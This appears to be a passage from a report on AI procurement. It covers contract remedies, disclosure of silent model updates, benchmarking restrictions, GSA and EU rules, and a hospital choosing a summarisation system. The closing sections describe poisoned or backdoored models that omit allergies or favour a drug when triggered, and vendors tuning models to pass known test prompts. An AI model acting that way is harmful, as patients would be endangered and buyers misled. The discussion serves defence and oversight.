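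To deter a vendor from breaking a contract term, the damages multiplied by the chance of detection must at least match what the vendor gains. For a gain of $200,000, this requires damages of $2 million at a 10% chance of detection and $20 million at a 1% chance, which may be closer to the odds of catching a vendor that quietly stores prompts. Vendors often cap their liability at about a year's fees, so a customer who pays $1 million a year could not recover enough in either case. But if regular testing raised the chance of detection to 30%, damages of about $670,000 would be enough. A buyer with limited bargaining power should therefore negotiate for the right to test before asking for a bigger penalty.

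A buyer can also tie the remedy to an event it is sure to notice. For example, the contract could give the vendor ten working days to produce the log entries for any 50 requests the buyer picks, and let the buyer leave with a refund if the vendor doesn't produce them. The vendor could still falsify the entries, but it could no longer avoid the remedy by withholding them.

No payment can make a leaked medical record private again. For that kind of harm, the more useful terms require the vendor to notify the buyer promptly, let the buyer suspend the service immediately, and make the vendor pay for informing the people affected.

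### How vendors disclose changes

A warranty about one version of a model gives little protection if the vendor can replace that version without telling anyone. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) measures how well outsiders can follow such changes. It defines an update as silent if it materially affects what users see and the vendor doesn't publicly disclose it. Such an update may leave the weights unchanged and instead alter a safety filter, a hidden instruction or the routing.

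The scorecard has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points, on version names, changelogs, differences between a vendor's chatbot and its API, retirement policies, the link between safety tests and versions, repeatable answers, and outside monitoring. One person scored nine companies that serve their own models, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but nobody independently scored the companies a second time.

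| Company | Points | Share of applicable points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% |
| xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek | 15 each | 40.5% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% |

The average was 16.4 points. Cohere has a higher percentage than OpenAI because the two questions about chatbots didn't apply to Cohere. Meta restricted access to its API during parts of the study, so the researchers couldn't check some of the criteria directly. A low score means that outsiders can't see the disclosure. It isn't evidence of misconduct.

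All nine companies put a version or date in their model names, but only five document a version that customers can pin. Only two publish a list of which version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. Eight companies keep a changelog, but these record launches more reliably than changes to existing models. Only two flag changes that affect safety.

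The weakest results concern safety tests. Seven companies publish numerical results, but none lets outsiders confirm that the model answering their requests is the one tested. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while OpenAI's API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't show how these correspond. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version, but some of its reported figures are the highest from several internal versions. A buyer who receives scan or drill results should insist that the vendor label them with the exact version on sale.

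Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts on four questions of their own. Six hosts got three points and Fireworks AI got two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Replicate labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, which the researchers consider the strongest link they found between a test and a served model. The customer must still trust Replicate to run the version the hash identifies, but both examples show that hosts can disclose more than most do.

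The researchers propose three triggers for disclosure. A large change in a model's abilities or refusals would require new safety tests, and a measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documents. A change to any component, such as the hidden instructions, filters, retrieval system, routing or tools, would require a logged notice. The component trigger is the easiest to put in a private contract because the parties don't have to agree on how large a change must be. The other two depend on thresholds, and vendors can tune a model to stay within a threshold on known test prompts while it changes elsewhere.

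### Terms that restrict testing

By Abraham and Bucknall's count, six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Only Cohere does so explicitly, banning use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader bans on competing uses that could plausibly extend to benchmarking. The five broader bans seem unlikely to stop a hospital from checking its own supplier, because the hospital isn't building a rival model. They matter more to independent testers, whose published results many buyers rely on. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

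Companies do enforce such terms. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products. According to press reports, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns.

Vendors have some good reasons for these restrictions. A competitor can copy a model by training on its answers, which takes thousands of systematic requests that look much like a benchmark. Tests that try to provoke harmful answers resemble misuse. A careless tester can also publish a bad score that came from the wrong settings. The risk of copying justifies a ban on using the answers to train a rival model, but not on measuring them. Abraham and Bucknall expect vendors to resist fixed rules for disclosing changes because these would raise compliance costs, expose vendors to more audits and make it harder to update models freely.

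The researchers want regulators to protect good-faith testing for governance, auditing or academic research. They suggest that testers might have to show non-commercial intent, so a company comparing products could fall outside the protection. It should therefore get permission in its contract:

> The customer and its auditors may test the service at any time, from ordinary accounts and without disclosing the questions. They may share the results with regulators and other customers. They may not use the answers to train a competing model. The vendor will not treat test requests differently or suspend an account for sending them. This clause overrides any terms that the customer's staff accept online.

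Without the last sentence, an employee who clicks "I agree" on a new version of the vendor's terms might give up the permission.

### US federal procurement rules

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for federal agencies, has a standard clause for language models. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and overrides conflicting vendor terms, including those users accept by clicking. The vendor must report a material violation within 72 hours. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation from its regulations, so it applies as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking.

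Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the vendor must disclose within seven days a material change that makes answers more biased or less truthful, or weakens safeguards. The government may run automated tests and suspend the model at any time. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the vendor is liable for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the affected order.

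The June draft was more detailed on several points, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). It banned vendors from training on government data, keeping it longer than the contract allowed or passing it to unauthorised parties. Vendors had to certify in writing that they had deleted the data, and keep audit logs that didn't capture it. They also had to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model or supplier. The government didn't have to reveal its test questions.

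Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy one part of GSA's approach, the combination of notice of a model change, access to the successor and the buyer's own tests. With notice alone, a buyer would know when the model will change but couldn't find out whether the new one works. Zava also points out that private buyers can't assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

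The clause is more useful for retention and undisclosed parties than for poisoning. In the final version, its duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this in the consultation, saying that obligations should follow the data rather than "the model's authorship". That is sensible for stored prompts, but a base model's developer may be the only company that knows what went into pretraining, even if it never handles the customer's data. PSC (2026), a contractors' trade association, called the draft's duties unworkable for developers that publish open weights. Such developers may have no contract with the companies that run their models.

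The clause does treat origin more carefully than many vendors do. It distinguishes open-weight models from "fully open" ones, whose developers also publish the training code and data. Vendors don't have to pass the rules on foreign control down to fully open models, but they do for open-weight ones. The distinction makes sense because weights alone don't show what a developer trained on.

Older federal guidance adds little on the four claims. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the Office of Management and Budget imposed documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors in December 2025, following an executive order against ideological bias in models. The June draft stated that vendors needn't disclose weights, source code or trade secrets, so an agency that wanted to scan a model for backdoors would have to negotiate access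 separately.

### Training-data summaries in the EU

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models released before then have until August 2027. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining model developers in August 2026. A general-purpose developer that breaks this duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act's highest penalty, which Penningtons gives as €35 million or 7% of turnover, is for banned uses of AI.

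A buyer can use a summary to refute a claim about a model's origin, for example if a vendor says it used only licensed text and the summary lists scraped websites. A summary is little help against poisoning, because the template only requires vendors to list the largest web domains they scraped, so 250 poisoned pages on obscure sites needn't appear. The summary also doesn't cover what happens to a customer's prompts.

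Later changes to a model are another gap. The Commission has an indicative threshold for how much computing a company can use to modify someone else's model before it becomes responsible as the model's provider. Abraham and Bucknall note that the threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the surrounding system, such as new hidden instructions.

### When regulators challenge a claim

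In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of patients' notes. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, a figure the attorney general called "likely inaccurate". Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and paid nothing.

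The settlement requires the company to explain clearly what its accuracy figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The agreement lasts five years, though the company told HIPAA Journal that the state could rescind it after one. Texas consumer law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024), so the state could have sought much more.

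A hospital could have questioned the figure without waiting for the state. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contains a severe hallucination, someone would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find none. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. Any buyer can ask how many summaries the vendor checked, who checked them and what counted as severe. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. Even at the advertised rate, up to about 54 could have contained a severe hallucination.

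Later cases involved claims more like those about training. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that IntelliVision, which had advertised face-recognition software trained on millions of faces, had used images of only about 100,000 people. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that Workado had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing found it 53% accurate on general writing. Both companies settled. The closest precedent for retention is from 2021, when the photo app Everalbum settled FTC allegations that it had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but had kept them. The settlement required it to delete those photos and face-recognition models it had developed from users' pictures.

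Regulators can compel a company to hand over internal records that few buyers could negotiate access to. A customer with good evidence of a false claim therefore has reason to complain to a regulator, even if its contract is weak. But investigations are rare and usually begin after customers have relied on the claim. Crowell & Moring reports that on 17 November 2026 New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI safety laws. The unit may lead to more investigations there, but it is too new to have a record.

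### A hospital chooses

Suppose a US hospital with a small IT team has four offers for a model that would draft 200 discharge summaries a day from doctors' notes. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires the hospital to have a written agreement with any company that handles identifiable patient data on its behalf.

The hospital starts by running 600 invented cases through each system and having doctors check the drafts. If a system makes no severe errors, its true rate of such errors on cases like these is probably below 0.5%, which could still mean one bad summary a day. The hospital decides that a doctor will check and sign every summary, whichever system it buys. It then sorts the vendors' claims by the evidence behind them.

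| Option | Resists poisoned data | Origin and fine-tuning | Prompts not kept | No hidden tools or parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model through a router | Promised | Model identity tested, history promised | Promised, though a canary could refute it | Promised, though bait and token counts could refute it |
| Direct contract with zero data retention (ZDR) | Promised | Promised, with later changes tested | Promised, and partly inspected if an audit covers it | Promised, though bait could refute it |
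| Service with attestation | Promised | Weights proved if the attestation covers them, history promised | Code proved, and inspected if somebody independent has read it | The same inside the protected machine, promised outside it |
| Open-weight model run in-house | Tested with scanners, otherwise unknown | File checked by hash, history promised | Inspected by the hospital | Inspected by the hospital |

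**The router** is the cheapest offer. The hospital can check for less than a dollar whether it is getting roughly the right model, but it can't sign a HIPAA agreement with a company it doesn't know is on the route. The canary findings also showed that privacy flags can fail. The hospital should send the router no text about real patients, even with names removed, because a rare diagnosis and a date may identify someone. It can use the router for public guidelines and invented cases.

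**The direct contract** removes the router and gives the hospital one company to hold responsible. Large customers have pushed for firmer terms since Anthropic began keeping some conversations in June. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that some now demand assurances or limit which models their staff may use. Anthropic and OpenAI collect metadata about business customers' use, so the contract should list which metadata they collect. The hospital should avoid file uploads and other features that ZDR doesn't cover, and should never send psychotherapy notes.

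The hospital's own software can replace names, record numbers and exact dates with codes, then restore them in the finished draft, but such software misses some. At 73,000 notes a year with five names each, a program that catches 99% of names would miss 3,650 a year. The hospital therefore still needs the HIPAA agreement and the ZDR warranty.

**The attested service** offers the strongest evidence an outside vendor can give about stored prompts, provided that the hospital's own software checks each machine before sending anything and an independent reviewer has read the code. If both conditions hold, the hospital can send identifiable notes, but it should still remove details that the summary doesn't need. Otherwise, it should treat the service like the direct contract.

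**Running an open-weight model in-house** keeps the notes inside the hospital. The hospital can block the server's outgoing connections and read its own logs, so it doesn't have to rely on anyone else's claims about retention or hidden tools. It needs to withhold very little text from the model, but it should prevent the model from changing a prescription, sending an email or opening records for patients other than the one it is summarising.

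With so few IT staff, this hospital is probably better off with the attested service, if both conditions hold. A badly run server of its own could expose more records than a careful vendor would. Staff can leave a detailed log switched on or install malicious routing software by mistake. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own notes, the weights may also memorise patients' details, so it has to protect every copy of the weights like a medical record.

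### What self-hosting leaves unsolved

Running a model on the hospital's own server doesn't undo poisoning that happened before the download. Blocking outgoing connections would stop a backdoor from sending data away, but it wouldn't stop the model from leaving an allergy out of a summary when a certain phrase appears in the notes, or from covertly favouring one company's drug.

If the hospital has the weights, it can run scanners that customers of a hosted model can't, but these can miss poison that has no trigger phrase. A matching hash doesn't show what data the developer trained the model on, or whether the developer built it on an undisclosed model. Open-weight licences usually disclaim all warranties, so the hospital may have nobody to claim against if the model is poisoned.

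A fully open model would let experts search the training data and check whether the model had used any poisoned source they found. The hospital couldn't read billions of pages itself, and many poisoned documents would look ordinary anyway. It can reduce the harm more cheaply by having separate software compare the drugs and allergies in each draft with the patient's record. If that software uses a language model, it should be built on an unrelated base model, because two models with the same base could share a backdoor.
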